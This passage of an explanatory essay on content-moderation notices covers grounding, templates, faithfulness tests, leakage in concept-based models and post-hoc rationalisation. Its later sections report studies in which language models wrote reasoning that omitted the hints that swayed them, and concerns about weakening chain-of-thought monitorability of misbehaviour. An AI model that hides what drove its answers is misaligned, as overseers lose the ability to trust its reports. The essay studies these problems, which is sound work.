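Yuan, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in *VARM-Bench*, using rationales about Chinese social media comments. GPT-5.5 reviewed 600 rationales, 300 from each of two models, and people rechecked the doubtful ones. Of the rationales that DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote without special training, 98.7% contained no unsupported claim, but only 22.8% gave a justification specific to the comment. The rest mostly restated the verdict. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model trained on annotated rationales, avoided unsupported claims in 91.3% of its rationales and gave a specific justification in 99.7%. A platform that optimised for grounding alone might therefore end up with notices that are true but don't explain the decision.

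### What a template prevents

Many of the errors in the meme study were about incidental details, such as describing a man in a checked bonnet as wearing a Santa hat. A notice with blanks only for a target, a protected characteristic and a comparison would leave out such details.

Templates keep out stray facts better than wrong attributions, because the fixed words can themselves be wrong about the post. Every removal notice under the rule on dehumanising comparisons includes the words "It makes a dehumanising comparison", which attribute the comparison to the post itself. If the extractor misses that the landlord's tenant was quoting someone, the program still prints this sentence about her post.

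Nor can a template stop a false slot value. Calabrese and colleagues found that their 2022 model sometimes filled slots with stereotypes from its training data. One post argued against letting sexually active couples adopt children, because their "sexual degeneracy" would harm them. The model put "women" in the slots for the target and the protected characteristic, although the post doesn't mention women. A program with a template for derogatory opinions would print this:

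> We removed your post. It expresses a derogatory opinion ("their sexual degeneracy will mess") about a target ("women") with a protected characteristic ("women").

The invented word also affects the outcome. With "couples" as the target and no protected characteristic, the decision rule would keep the post up. In another case, the model gave "apes" as the target of a post complaining about foxes that steal food from pets. This error would not have led to a removal, because the model left the protected characteristic blank, but a notice to someone who had reported the post would have named apes as the target.

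The wording of the notice about "women" gives the reader no sign of the error. A template could include a slot for a confidence score, but only if the extractor supplies a useful one. Because the notice puts the word in quotation marks, the post's author can see at once that she never wrote it. The same error in a free-form rationale, such as "your post demeans women", would be easier to mistake for an interpretation.

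A correct decision is weak evidence that the tuple is correct. In *VARM-Bench*, each model writes a rationale with six marked values: the target, its type, whether the post names it openly, the author's stance, the harmful or non-harmful label, and the category. A fixed program extracts these values and compares them with a human-checked record. GPT-5.5 scored 97.6 out of 100 on the label, but got all six values right for only 55.4% of comments. Among the comments it labelled correctly, 43.2% had an error in at least one other value. Yuan and colleagues point out that some of these errors are reasonable alternatives, because the benchmark accepts only one reading of each comment and people also disagree about some values. Even if half of the errors were harmless, about one in five correct decisions would come with a wrong tuple.

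### Copying only from the post

Calabrese and colleagues suggest preventing invented fillers by letting the extractor use only words from the post. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a program can block every token that wouldn't continue a sequence found in the post. Alternatively, the model can write freely, and the program can then reject the tuple if any value is missing from the post. Either method would have kept "women" out of the notice about couples.

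Without such a constraint, models miscopy surprisingly often. In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked three small open models to reproduce passages from contracts, scientific articles, code and random character strings. On average, the output matched the passage exactly 51.9% of the time. The models changed characters, stopped early or ran on past the end. These passages are often far longer than a phrase in a post, so an extractor for moderation should do better.

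When Zhang and colleagues added a rule that restricted the output to continuations found in the source, the average stayed at 51.6%. A simpler rule that always copied the longest match got 26.3%. The rules could make the model copy, but they couldn't identify where the right passage started and ended. The paper's learned method, which also predicts when to stop, reached 70.3%, and 95.2% with additional training of the underlying models.

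Choosing the wrong words is a problem in moderation too. Another PLEAD post dehumanised people with brown skin and also mentioned Jews. The 2022 model tagged the insult correctly but gave Jews as its target. Every word in that tuple comes from the post, so a copying rule would have let it through. The rule could even cause such errors if the extractor must fill every slot, so designers should let the extractor leave a slot empty.

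### A separate check for each kind of statement

A more ambitious remedy is to check each statement with something other than the model that made it. Xiao and Dang (2026), in *VeriSpoof*, do this for a model that detects synthetic speech. Its rationales consist of statements in fixed fields, and each type of statement has its own checker, a function that takes the recording and the statement and returns true or false without involving the model:

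- statements about loudness, background noise and other properties of the sound, against measurements of the recording
- statements about added noise, echo or compression, against a log of what the researchers did to the recording
- statements about which seconds are synthetic, against labels
- statements about the system that generated the speech, against records of that system

The model gave the right speech level for at least 95% of recordings in every test set, and the right frequency range for 64% to 91%. Unlike an overall accuracy figure, these separate figures let an auditor see which kinds of statement to distrust.

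The scheme is weaker outside the laboratory, where an analyst with an unknown recording has no labels or log and can check only the measurements. The model is meant to call a recording fake if and only if it states that some part is synthetic, and contradicting its statements about the sound never changed the decision in the tests. The statements the analyst can check therefore don't affect the decision. Passing every check would not by itself make a rationale faithful, because, as Xiao and Dang note, a model can decide from the audio and write a matching rationale alongside the decision.

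Moderation has the same difficulty. A program can check part of what a notice contains, but usually not the part in dispute:

| Slot | What a program can confirm | What it cannot confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted words | The post contains them | They are an attack, and the author's own |
| Rule | The text matches the policy in force that day | The rule fits the post |
| Hash match (a file's digital fingerprint equals one in a database) | The fingerprints are equal | The database entry is correct, and the user wasn't sharing the file to condemn it |
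| Target | The words are in the post, or the option is on the list | The insult is aimed at this target |
| Intent, stance, sarcasm | The value is one of the permitted options | The value is right |

Even careful readers can disagree about whether a rule fits a post. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, two of the researchers looked at posts on which two models disagreed and judged which model's quotations from the policy better supported its decision. The researchers' Cohen's kappa was only 0.25, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. These posts were hard cases because they were selected for disagreement between the models, but they are also the kind of cases that people appeal.

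People can agree on a comment's stance even though a string search cannot find it. When three trained reviewers independently annotated 200 of the *VARM-Bench* comments, their agreement on stance was 0.914 (Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement). GPT-5.5 scored 76.1 out of 100 for stance. Models had particular trouble with comments that contain abusive words without abusing anyone, such as quotations and rebuttals. On sets of comments chosen for such words, GPT-5.5 and two other large models got the whole record right for an average of 66.4% of the harmful comments but only 35.3% of the harmless ones. A platform could estimate its own error rate for stance by having trained people check a sample of tuples, which would take much less work than checking every notice.

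For some posts, the text alone doesn't show whether an explanation is true. A slur can be an insult from an outsider and a term of pride or friendship within the group it refers to. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight language models and moderation systems on 300 posts containing one of three such slurs, which members of the communities concerned had annotated. The annotators had to be told to assume that the author belonged to the group, since the words alone don't settle it. A check on quoted words would pass for all of these posts, however the author meant the slur. No system reliably agreed with the annotators. Adding explicit definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt changed the models' justifications more than their decisions.

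## Faithfulness: does the explanation report what produced the decision?

In the experiment on reclaimed slurs, adding definitions to the prompt mostly changed the justifications rather than the decisions. If the justifications had produced the decisions, both should have changed together, so the justifications were probably not very faithful.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning behind a model's prediction. They think confusing faithfulness with plausibility is dangerous. In their example, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge would mistake it for the model's actual reasoning.

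We therefore can't measure an explanation's faithfulness by asking readers whether it seems right or by checking whether it helps them. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights random content words when a model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with this program because the highlighted punctuation would make them doubt the wrong answers. But the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached any answer.

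They also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation is simpler than the process it describes, so it always leaves something out, and for some inputs the omission will matter. It is more useful to ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given kind of input. A platform's notices might be faithful for posts with banned links but much less faithful for sarcastic posts.

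### Four premises

Template-based explanations look faithful by design, since the program can print only what the record contains. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that such a claim needs testing like any other. Spelled out, the argument for it has four premises:

1. The text is a function of the tuple.
2. The decision is a function of the tuple.
3. Each slot value means what its label means, and carries no other information.
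4. Nothing outside the tuple affected the outcome.

The outcome is what the platform does to the post, which can differ from the decision *d* that the rule returns. If all four premises are true, the notice reports values that determined the outcome. But the template guarantees only the first premise, which is also the easiest to check, by generating the text again from the stored tuple and comparing it with the notice. A tuple that a model invented after the removal would also pass this check.

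### A decision computed from recorded answers

The decision is a function of the tuple only if engineers build the system that way. *SemTree* (Gao, Ding and Sun, 2026) turns a rule into a tree of questions, each with written criteria for answering Yes, No or Unknown. A separate model, the judge, reads the case and answers one question at a time, giving a probability for each option. Each answer determines the next question, and the end of the branch gives the decision. The path through the tree serves as the evidence tuple, the judge as the extractor *g*, and the tree as the decision rule *f*.

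A program builds the tree from cases with known outcomes. At each point it picks the question *q* with the highest information gain:

IG(*q*) = H(*S*) − Σₐ (|*S*ₐ| / |*S*|) × H(*S*ₐ)

*S* is the set of cases that reach this point, *S*ₐ contains those for which the judge gives answer *a*, and H is entropy, the remaining uncertainty about the outcome. Suppose *S* has 100 cases and half are violations, so H(*S*) is 1 bit. The judge answers Yes for 50 cases, 45 of them violations, and No for the other 50, 5 of them violations. Each group has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, so the question reduces the entropy by 0.53 bits. Because the program uses the judge's actual answers, the tree suits that judge and may work badly with another.

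The main test was ShARC, a dataset in which a user asks whether a written rule applies to them. The system can answer yes, no or irrelevant, or ask for more information. The tree got 67.70% of the 8,276 test cases right, with an average of 2.99 questions per case. The same judge got 68.23% when asked directly for the final answer, or about 44 more cases. Making the decision depend on recorded answers therefore reduced accuracy very little on this test. Nearly a third of the tree's decisions were still wrong, but their paths faithfully record how the system reached them.

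Gao and colleagues also tried a Chinese advertising policy. One clause prohibits claims that a product makes people taller, unless the claim concerns the development of minors. They compared a single question about the whole clause with a question about the claim followed by one about the exemption, on 65 product listings:

| Questions | Violations caught | False positives | Misses | Precision | Recall |
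|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole clause at once | 18 | 24 | 0 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| Claim, then exemption | 15 | 5 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

Splitting the clause reduced total errors from 24 to 8, though the sample is small. A regulator who cares mainly about misses might still prefer the single question. One of the misses was a seaweed calcium supplement sold as a "height-growth artifact". The judge correctly found a height claim. It then answered Yes to the question about minors, with a probability of 0.51, although the listing doesn't mention a child or an age.

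A template could turn this path into "We took no action, because the claim about height concerns minors." This explanation is faithful because it reports the answer that led to the decision, even though that answer was wrong about the listing. It doesn't show that Yes and No were almost equally likely. When a reviewer changed only this answer to No, the program ran the tree again and found the violation.

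A true record of the path can still mislead, because some steps make no difference. In one ShARC case, the rule is that people who are new to tax credits must order a claim form. The user asks whether they need the form, but has only said where they live. The path was:

- Do the details given show that the user meets a condition of the rule? Unknown (0.94)
- Does the user's question concern the subject of the rule? Yes (0.90)
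- Do the details given show that the user fails the condition? Unknown (0.79)
- Decision: ask for more information

At that point in the tree, the question about failing the condition is idle, because every answer to it leads to the same decision. Gao and colleagues found two idle questions, which the judge had to answer in 1,786 test cases, more than a fifth of the total. The program had kept them because the answers separated the training cases slightly, without changing the majority outcome on any branch. Even if all four premises held for this system, a notice that listed every answer as a reason would include some that made no difference to the decision. A program can detect idle questions by checking whether other answers would change the decision, and leave them out of the notice.

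*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for explanations made of passages from the input, discusses systems of this kind, in which one model selects passages and another decides from those passages alone. It calls them "inherently faithful" and doesn't score their faithfulness. The deciding model can use only the selected passages, but the selecting model has read the whole post. It might select "are parasites" when the post as a whole seems hateful, and something bland when it doesn't. The passage would then signal a verdict that the selecting model had already reached.

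### Slots that carry more than their labels

Researchers call this problem leakage. They have studied it mostly in concept bottleneck models. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues tested these models on knee x-rays and photographs of birds in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). Their bird model predicts 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, then predicts one of 200 species from those attributes alone. These two parts correspond to the extractor *g* and the decision rule *f*. A user can correct a wrong attribute and see how the prediction changes.

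The attributes may encode more information than their names suggest. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" because the team helps it predict "male". Such leakage doesn't lower accuracy, so it is easy to overlook.

Concept scores can also carry extra information when nothing in the training rewards it. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to score handwritten digits on two concepts, "is 4" and "is 5". After that training had finished, a second network learned to tell from these two scores whether a digit was odd or even. The images contained no 4s or 5s, so the true value of both concepts was always "no" and the second network should have been right half the time. It was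 right 69% of the time, because the scores also reflected how close the first network came to classifying each image as a 4 or a 5, which helps to identify the digit.

A missing slot makes leakage worse. In another of their tests, the label depended on three independent facts, but the model had slots for only two. A predictor given the true values of those two facts reaches an AUC of 0.875 (the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one). The model reached 0.999 because its two slots also carried information about the missing fact. A moderation tuple without a slot for negative stance could leak in the same way. The score for "dehumanising comparison" might drop whenever an author quotes someone else, which would improve the decisions but make the slot's label inaccurate.

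Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure how much a slot reveals about the final label beyond what its true value would reveal:

CTL = max(0, [I(*ĉ*; *y*) − I(*c*; *y*)] / H(*y*))

In this formula, *ĉ* is the predicted value of the slot, *c* the true value and *y* the label. *I* is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. A slot without leakage scores 0.

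Ordinary accuracy figures can miss even severe leakage. On a set of synthetic images, Parisini and colleagues compared two models that both had an accuracy of 1.000 on concepts and labels. They gave each model's decision rule the true concept values. One rule did as well as a rule trained on true values, but the other's accuracy was 0.674 lower because it had learned to rely on the extra information in the predicted values. If a moderation system worked like the second model, a reviewer who corrected its slots could make its decisions worse.

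A low leakage score doesn't prove that a model is faithful. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four architectures and reports leakage scores near zero for one of them, ECBM. Its scores are low because it predicts the label from the image, so its decision doesn't depend on its concepts.

An obvious remedy is to allow only hard slot values, such as yes or no, instead of scores. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), models achieved high accuracy using soft scores for concepts that were uninformative by design. With hard values, accuracy fell to about 0.5, as expected for uninformative concepts. Moderation tuples have an advantage here because they mostly contain quoted words or listed options. A score with two decimals has 101 possible values and can carry up to 6.7 bits of information. A yes-or-no slot can carry at most one bit, but that is still enough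 to encode whether the post should be removed.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that leakage is not necessarily bad, because real sets of concepts are usually incomplete. A model that has to recognise reptiles without a concept for scales can be accurate only if other slots carry the missing information. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that such a model can still respond properly to corrections, provided its training also rewards good predictions from the true concept values. If the concepts are incomplete, a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either.

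This is a reasonable position for a model whose users mainly want accurate predictions. It is less convincing for moderation notices, because the author of a post can't contest information stored in a slot labelled as something else. When decisions often depend on something the tuple lacks, the platform would do better to add a slot or send those cases to a person.

### The named criterion or overall harmfulness

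Even with hard slots, a model may answer a different question from the one in its prompt. If asked whether a post contains instructions for violence, it might answer yes because the post seems violent in general. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, tested this by having models judge the same text under different criteria. A text is unsafe under the intention criterion if its author has a harmful aim, and under the demonstration criterion if it contains usable methods or details someone could imitate. The question "how do I kill a person and get away with it?" is unsafe only under the intention criterion, since it describes no method, but Llama-3.1-70B labelled it unsafe under both.

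Existing datasets don't label each criterion separately, so the researchers created labels with a scheme called DECO. GPT-4.1 scored each text from 0 to 10 on six factors without seeing the criteria, and fixed formulas converted the scores into labels. For example, a text is labelled unsafe on the demonstration criterion if it scores above 3 for a harmful theme and above 4 for either procedural steps or concrete detail. To check the labels, five people judged 200 of the texts. The majority judgment matched DECO's label on 84% of texts for intention and 98% for demonstration.

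The results below give the share of texts for which a model got both criteria right. They are split by whether the two criteria call for the same label or different ones:

| Model | Civil Comments, same | Civil Comments, different | ToxicChat, same | ToxicChat, different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.99 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.17 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.06 |
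| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.15 |

On the ToxicChat texts (real conversations with chatbots) where the labels for the two criteria differ, all four models got both labels right less often than the 25% expected from tossing a coin for each criterion. A model that gives the same verdict under both criteria always gets one of them wrong on these texts. Yet the same models had accuracies of 0.90 to 0.94 on ToxicChat's original labels, which merge all kinds of harm.

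Confusion between criteria doesn't fully explain the errors, because on ToxicChat the models often disagreed with the DECO labels even when both criteria called for the same label. Civil Comments gives cleaner results, but the models made a different error there, typically missing a hostile aim and calling the comment safe under both criteria. On either dataset, a filled slot labelled "contains instructions" is weak evidence that the model found any instructions.

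Zhang and colleagues conclude that putting a criterion in a prompt doesn't show that the model uses it. They recommend linking each decision explicitly to specific types of evidence, as DECO does. But DECO is in effect an evidence tuple with a threshold rule, and a language model fills its slots, so overall harmfulness could influence the factor scores too. The agreement with human annotators is some reassurance.

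The results of the image-and-text benchmark *RuleSafe-VL* also suggest that models identify harmful content better than they apply rules to it. The benchmark breaks a moderation decision into steps and scores ten models on each:

| Step | Best model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Identify which parts of the policy the post meets (F1) | 69.3 | 91.2 |
| Identify how parts of the policy interact, for instance when an exception overrides a ban (F1) | 64.8 | 86.7 |
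| Recognise whether the evidence is enough to decide (F1) | 64.5 | 88.9 |
| Judge the same post correctly under every context supplied (accuracy) | 35.4 | 84.2 |

The last row is the closest to a test of faithfulness. The image and words stay the same while the audience or purpose changes, so a model that reacts only to the content will fail. The contrast is clearest in LLaVAGuard-7B, a safety-trained model, which had the highest F1 of any model on the parts of the policy about visible content (83.7) but only 35.9 on the parts about why someone posted the content. An extractor like this would fill the violence slot fairly well but the purpose slot badly.

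Spelling out the rules and their interactions in the prompt didn't reliably help models recognise insufficient evidence. It changed their F1 on that step by between −3.8 and +5.5 points. A model that treats insufficient evidence as sufficient will tend to fill slots it should leave empty, and the template will print the guesses as findings.

### What affects the outcome from outside the tuple

In the examples so far, the platform did whatever the decision rule returned. On a real platform, other inputs, *u*, can also affect the outcome, which is then *F*(*E*, *u*). A notice that reports only *E* is incomplete whenever *u* changed the outcome.

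Thresholds are the least visible of them. Suppose an extractor gives "are parasites" a score of 0.72 for being dehumanising, and the program fills the slot if the score is at least 0.70. If the platform raises this threshold to 0.75 during an election, the slot is left empty and the same post stays up. In a test of *SemTree* on sorting 3,079 queries from bank customers, choosing the threshold for answers by its effect on the whole tree rather than question by question raised accuracy from 82.04% to 84.83%. This setting therefore changed the decision for at least 86 queries.

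Account history can determine the penalty. Suppose two people post "Immigrants are parasites", and the platform removes both posts but also suspends one of the accounts because it had three earlier violations. If the notice to the suspended user mentions only the comparison to parasites, it explains the removal faithfully but not the suspension, because it omits the earlier violations.

User reports often determine whether the system examines a post. If two people post the same sentence and only one is reported, the rule explains why the reported post was in violation, but not why the platform removed it and left the other one up, which may be what the author is complaining about.

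A human override can leave the stored tuple in conflict with the outcome. Suppose the extractor finds no protected characteristic and the rule returns "keep", but a reviewer knows that the target's name is local slang for an ethnic group and clicks "remove". The stored tuple still supports "keep". In *SemTree*, reviewers instead correct the answer to a question and copy the supporting words from the text, and the program works out the new decision. The export records who made the correction and under which version of the rule. This makes the override part of the evidence, but it takes the reviewer some extra work.

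The platform can handle the other inputs the same way, by adding slots for the threshold, the number of earlier violations and the source of the case, and printing whichever of them mattered. There is little research on how often they matter. *RuleSafe-VL* leaves out account-level enforcement and any rule that depends on a user's private history. Zhang and colleagues list speaker identity, conversational context and a platform's enforcement priorities among the factors that DECO doesn't cover.

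### Why the extractor filled the slot

If all four premises hold, the notice correctly reports that the platform removed a post because "are parasites" counted as a dehumanising comparison, but it doesn't explain why those words counted. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that in their design "the tree never looks at the case itself", and only the judge does.

Few readers will need the explanation when the comparison is with parasites. But if a post praises immigrants as "worker bees" and the extractor tags those words as dehumanising, its author will want to know whether the platform prohibits every comparison with insects or the system misclassified her praise as contempt. No slot contains the answer. Designers can add narrower slots, such as one for comparisons with animals and one for praise, which moves part of the judgement from the extractor into the rule, as splitting the advertising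 clause did. However, a model still has to fill each of these slots, and the reasons for its choices remain hidden.

In *Gated Concept Adapters*, Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026) try to make the inside of a classifier easier to inspect by passing its prediction through a small set of internal variables. A language model then names each variable from the phrases that activate it most. On toxicity detection, performance stayed close to that of an ordinary classifier. But the researchers caution that a name can sound plausible when the evidence for it is weak. If a template printed such names as grounds for removal, it would add another set of labels that might not match what the variables represent.

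### Testing what the decision depended on

The most common tests delete words and observe the effect. Let *m*(*x*) be the score that a model gives its predicted outcome for post *x*, and let *r* be the words that the explanation cites. DeYoung and colleagues define two measures:

- comprehensiveness = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*x* without *r*)
- sufficiency = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*r* alone)

Comprehensiveness measures how far the model's score falls when the cited words are removed. A large drop is good because it suggests that the words were important to the decision. Sufficiency measures how far the score falls when only the cited words are kept, so a good value is close to zero, which suggests that those words were enough for the decision.

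Consider an invented example. A user writes, "Immigrants are parasites. And you, shut your filthy mouth." A classifier scores the post, and the platform removes everything that scores 0.80 or more. A separate extractor then fills the slots, and the notice cites "are parasites". An engineer runs the classifier again on altered versions of the post:

| Text given to the classifier | Score | Outcome |
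|---|---|---|
| Whole post | 0.93 | Removed |
| Without "are parasites" | 0.91 | Removed |
| "are parasites" alone | 0.38 | Kept |
| Without the second sentence | 0.42 | Kept |

Comprehensiveness is 0.93 − 0.91 = 0.02 and sufficiency is 0.93 − 0.38 = 0.55, which are both poor scores. The post would have been removed even without the cited words, but not without the insult to another user. The post does compare immigrants to parasites, so the notice is grounded, and most readers would find it convincing. But the comparison had almost no influence on the removal.

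The last row is important because a small drop doesn't always mean that the cited words were irrelevant. If the post had scored 0.92 without the second sentence, either sentence would have been enough alone. Deleting one would then have changed little, and the notice would have been incomplete rather than unfaithful. An engineer who deletes only the cited words can't tell this case from one in which they were irrelevant.

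A comprehensiveness score also needs a baseline, because deleting any words may lower a model's confidence. DeYoung and colleagues used film reviews to test LIME, a method that estimates the importance of words by altering the text many times. Its average comprehensiveness was 0.187, compared with 0.058 for randomly chosen words. Ranjbar and colleagues use the same kind of baseline inside a model. They compare the effect of switching off the internal variables that most support a prediction with the effect of switching off the same number at random.

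Developers can cheat on deletion tests. Texts with missing words look unusual, so a developer can make a model detect them and respond differently without changing its answers to ordinary texts. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) demonstrates this. On one dataset, the trick raised the comprehensiveness of randomly chosen words from 0.05 to 0.65, while the F1 of the predictions stayed at 58.2. An outside auditor should therefore be careful about relying on deletion tests that the platform could have prepared for.

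Counterfactual edits avoid broken sentences by changing the post into another natural one. The notice about immigrants implies that "Immigrants are electricians" and "Artists are parasites" should both stay up, and that "Refugees are parasites" should come down if the policy protects refugees. If the platform's system decides otherwise, the notice didn't describe what the system responds to. The edits have to be small, since larger ones may change the post's tone as well as the slot being tested.

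Replay is even simpler for a system that decides from the tuple, because a program only has to change one slot and run the decision rule again. Under the rule on dehumanising comparisons, emptying any one of the slots for the target, the protected characteristic or the comparison changes the decision from "remove" to "keep", so all three were necessary for removal. Replay also reveals questions whose answers don't affect the decision, like the one about tax credits.

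Replay has to go through the component that made the decision. In the invented example, the engineer could empty the comparison slot and run the decision rule *f*, which would return "keep". That result would not show that the explanation is faithful, because *f* played no part in the removal. The classifier did not read the slots, so changing them cannot affect its score of 0.93.

Replay also doesn't detect leakage, because emptying the comparison slot will still change the decision even if the slot really reflects the model's overall impression of the post. To test for leakage, the engineer has to edit the post and check whether the slot changes. For example, adding a rude sentence about the weather to "Artists are parasites" shouldn't affect whether the extractor finds a protected characteristic, so if that slot fills when the post gets ruder, its label is wrong.

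A platform could run these tests on a sample of notices, such as 1,000 removals under each rule, and count how often the outcome changes when someone edits out the cited ground. Suppose it changes in 960 cases under the rule on threats and in 610 under the rule on dehumanising comparisons. Some of the 390 remaining posts in the second group will have broken another rule too, but the notices for the rest cited a ground that didn't affect the decision. These figures would provide the graded, task-by-task measure that Jacovi and Goldberg ask for and help engineers decide which rule to work on.

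## Post-hoc rationalisation: reasons composed after the decision

A post-hoc rationalisation is a reason that a person or program composes after a decision, independently of what caused it, and presents as the cause. When a notice cites a ground that made no difference to the removal, that ground often comes from a search that began after the decision.

The important word is "independently". Suppose that a moderator removes a post because it links to a banned site, and that the post also insults another user. That afternoon the post's author asks why the platform removed it. A support agent could respond with:

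- an accurate later report: the agent looks up the moderator's log entry and answers that the post linked to a banned site
- an honest error: the agent reads the log entry for a different post by mistake, and answers that the post was an advertisement
- a lie: the agent knows about the link but blames the insult, because the platform keeps its list of banned sites secret
- a post-hoc rationalisation: the agent doesn't look at the log, rereads the post, notices the insult, and answers that the moderator removed the post for it

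The agent who lies and the agent who rationalises give the same answer, but only the liar knows it is false. A rationalisation can also be true by luck. If the moderator had acted on the insult, the agent who reread the post would have given the same answer and been correct, while the agent who checked the log would have changed their answer. This suggests that explanations in general can be tested by changing the cause, keeping the post and the decision the same, and checking whether the stated reason changes.

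A language model may settle on a verdict before it generates the first word of its reasoning. Reasons that appear before the verdict in its output can therefore still be rationalisations composed after the decision.

### How people explain their own choices

The best-known evidence about people comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). In one study, shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and picked the one they thought was best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it could have affected their choice, virtually all said no.

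Nisbett and Wilson argue that people have little direct access to what causes their judgements, and explain them using general ideas about what usually makes someone like a thing. In another of their studies, students judged a job applicant from a file whose details varied, such as whether she had spilled coffee during the interview. The students then rated how much each detail had influenced them. Their ratings closely matched the guesses of people who had never seen the file, but mostly didn't match the details' actual effects.

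The stockings study doesn't rule out that a shopper was honest when she denied that position mattered to her, since she may have examined the pairs from left to right and kept the latest one whenever she saw no difference. But if she praised the weave of the pair she chose, that can't have been why she preferred it, because the other pairs had the same weave.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) removed this kind of doubt in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed one, they often justified a choice they hadn't made, sometimes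 citing features that the face they had actually chosen lacked. One man said he liked earrings, although the woman he had picked wore none.

The explanations for swapped and unswapped photographs differed little in emotion, detail or certainty, which suggests that tone is a poor way to recognise a rationalisation. But both experiments involve quick choices about taste. A moderator who works through a written checklist has better evidence about her own reasons than a shopper does, especially if she records each answer as she goes.

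### Explanations that omit what influenced the answer

Turpin, Michael and colleagues ran a comparable experiment on language models in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions from 13 reasoning tasks and biased the models towards particular answers. In some tests, the question followed worked examples whose correct answer was always option A. In others, the user suggested a wrong answer, which lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The models wrote step-by-step arguments for their wrong answers before giving them, but only one of the 426 such explanations that the researchers reviewed mentioned what had biased the model.

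Those models are now obsolete and had no special training in reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested models with such training. They asked each question twice, once with a hint in the prompt and once without. The hint might be a user's opinion or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it, so they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned that influence. It did 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. The unfaithful reasoning was usually longer than the faithful reasoning, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

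Newer models won't necessarily do better. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes researchers' worry that written reasoning may become less informative as training methods change and models grow. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the system card of OpenAI's Astra model, which reports that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI offer part of an explanation in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026). They found that models get better at reasoning without writing the steps down as pretraining improves.

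These studies of monitorability mostly measure whether an observer can detect misbehaviour, which is a narrower question than faithfulness. They still matter for moderation because a model that can judge a post without intermediate steps does not need to write out its reasons, and what it does write may have little to do with the verdict.

### Judging the same text under different labels

Language models also judge other texts, which is closer to moderation than answering quiz questions is. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested whether irrelevant labels change such a judge's verdicts and explanations. In most experiments, a language model wrote two paraphrases of the same summary, and one of five small open models chose the better one and explained its choice. The researchers changed only the labels. One summary might be labelled as written by a language model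 and the other as written by older software, or the labels might be swapped, replaced with meaningless badges or left out.

The clearest evidence of rationalisation comes from cases where the reasons changed although the text and the verdict did not. When the verdict stayed the same, Mistral-7B's explanation used language that suited the label in about 43% of cases, compared with 25% to 35% for Llama-3.1-8B and 10% or less for the other three models. The meaningless badges affected the two susceptible models about as much as the other labels did.

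The effect on the verdicts is harder to interpret. When the researchers added the correct labels, all of the resulting change in the judges' verdicts went towards the summary the labels favoured, but almost none of it did when they swapped the labels. Judges that simply followed labels would have followed the swapped ones too. Perhaps the presence of any labels pushed the judges towards the same summary. These figures are also shares of the total change, which could be small.

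Tapwal and colleagues tried two remedies. One gave the judge four criteria to consider before its verdict: accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. The other, called Proof-Before-Preference, made the judge write notes on each criterion with supporting quotations, then locked the notes and allowed it to score the summaries from them alone. To test the remedies, the researchers padded one summary with redundant text and counted how many explanations matched this cue, for instance by treating length as detail:

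| Instructions to the judge | Explanations that matched the cue |
|---|---|
| Give a verdict and explain it | 30–55% |
| Consider four criteria first | 48–70% |
| Lock the evidence, then score it | 15–26% |

Listing criteria made things worse, probably because padding can be mistaken for completeness. Fixed headings alone therefore don't prevent rationalisation, and may even make an irrelevant influence look like a legitimate reason. Locking the evidence helped. This resembles a system that fills an evidence tuple first and decides from it. However, the judge still sees the labels while it writes its notes, so they can affect the evidence before it is locked. The judge with locked evidence also called 82% to 94% of the unlabelled pairs a tie. That is a sensible verdict on two paraphrases, but the study doesn't show how well the method works when one text is better, and it doesn't report confidence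 intervals.

### Reasoning written backwards from a known answer

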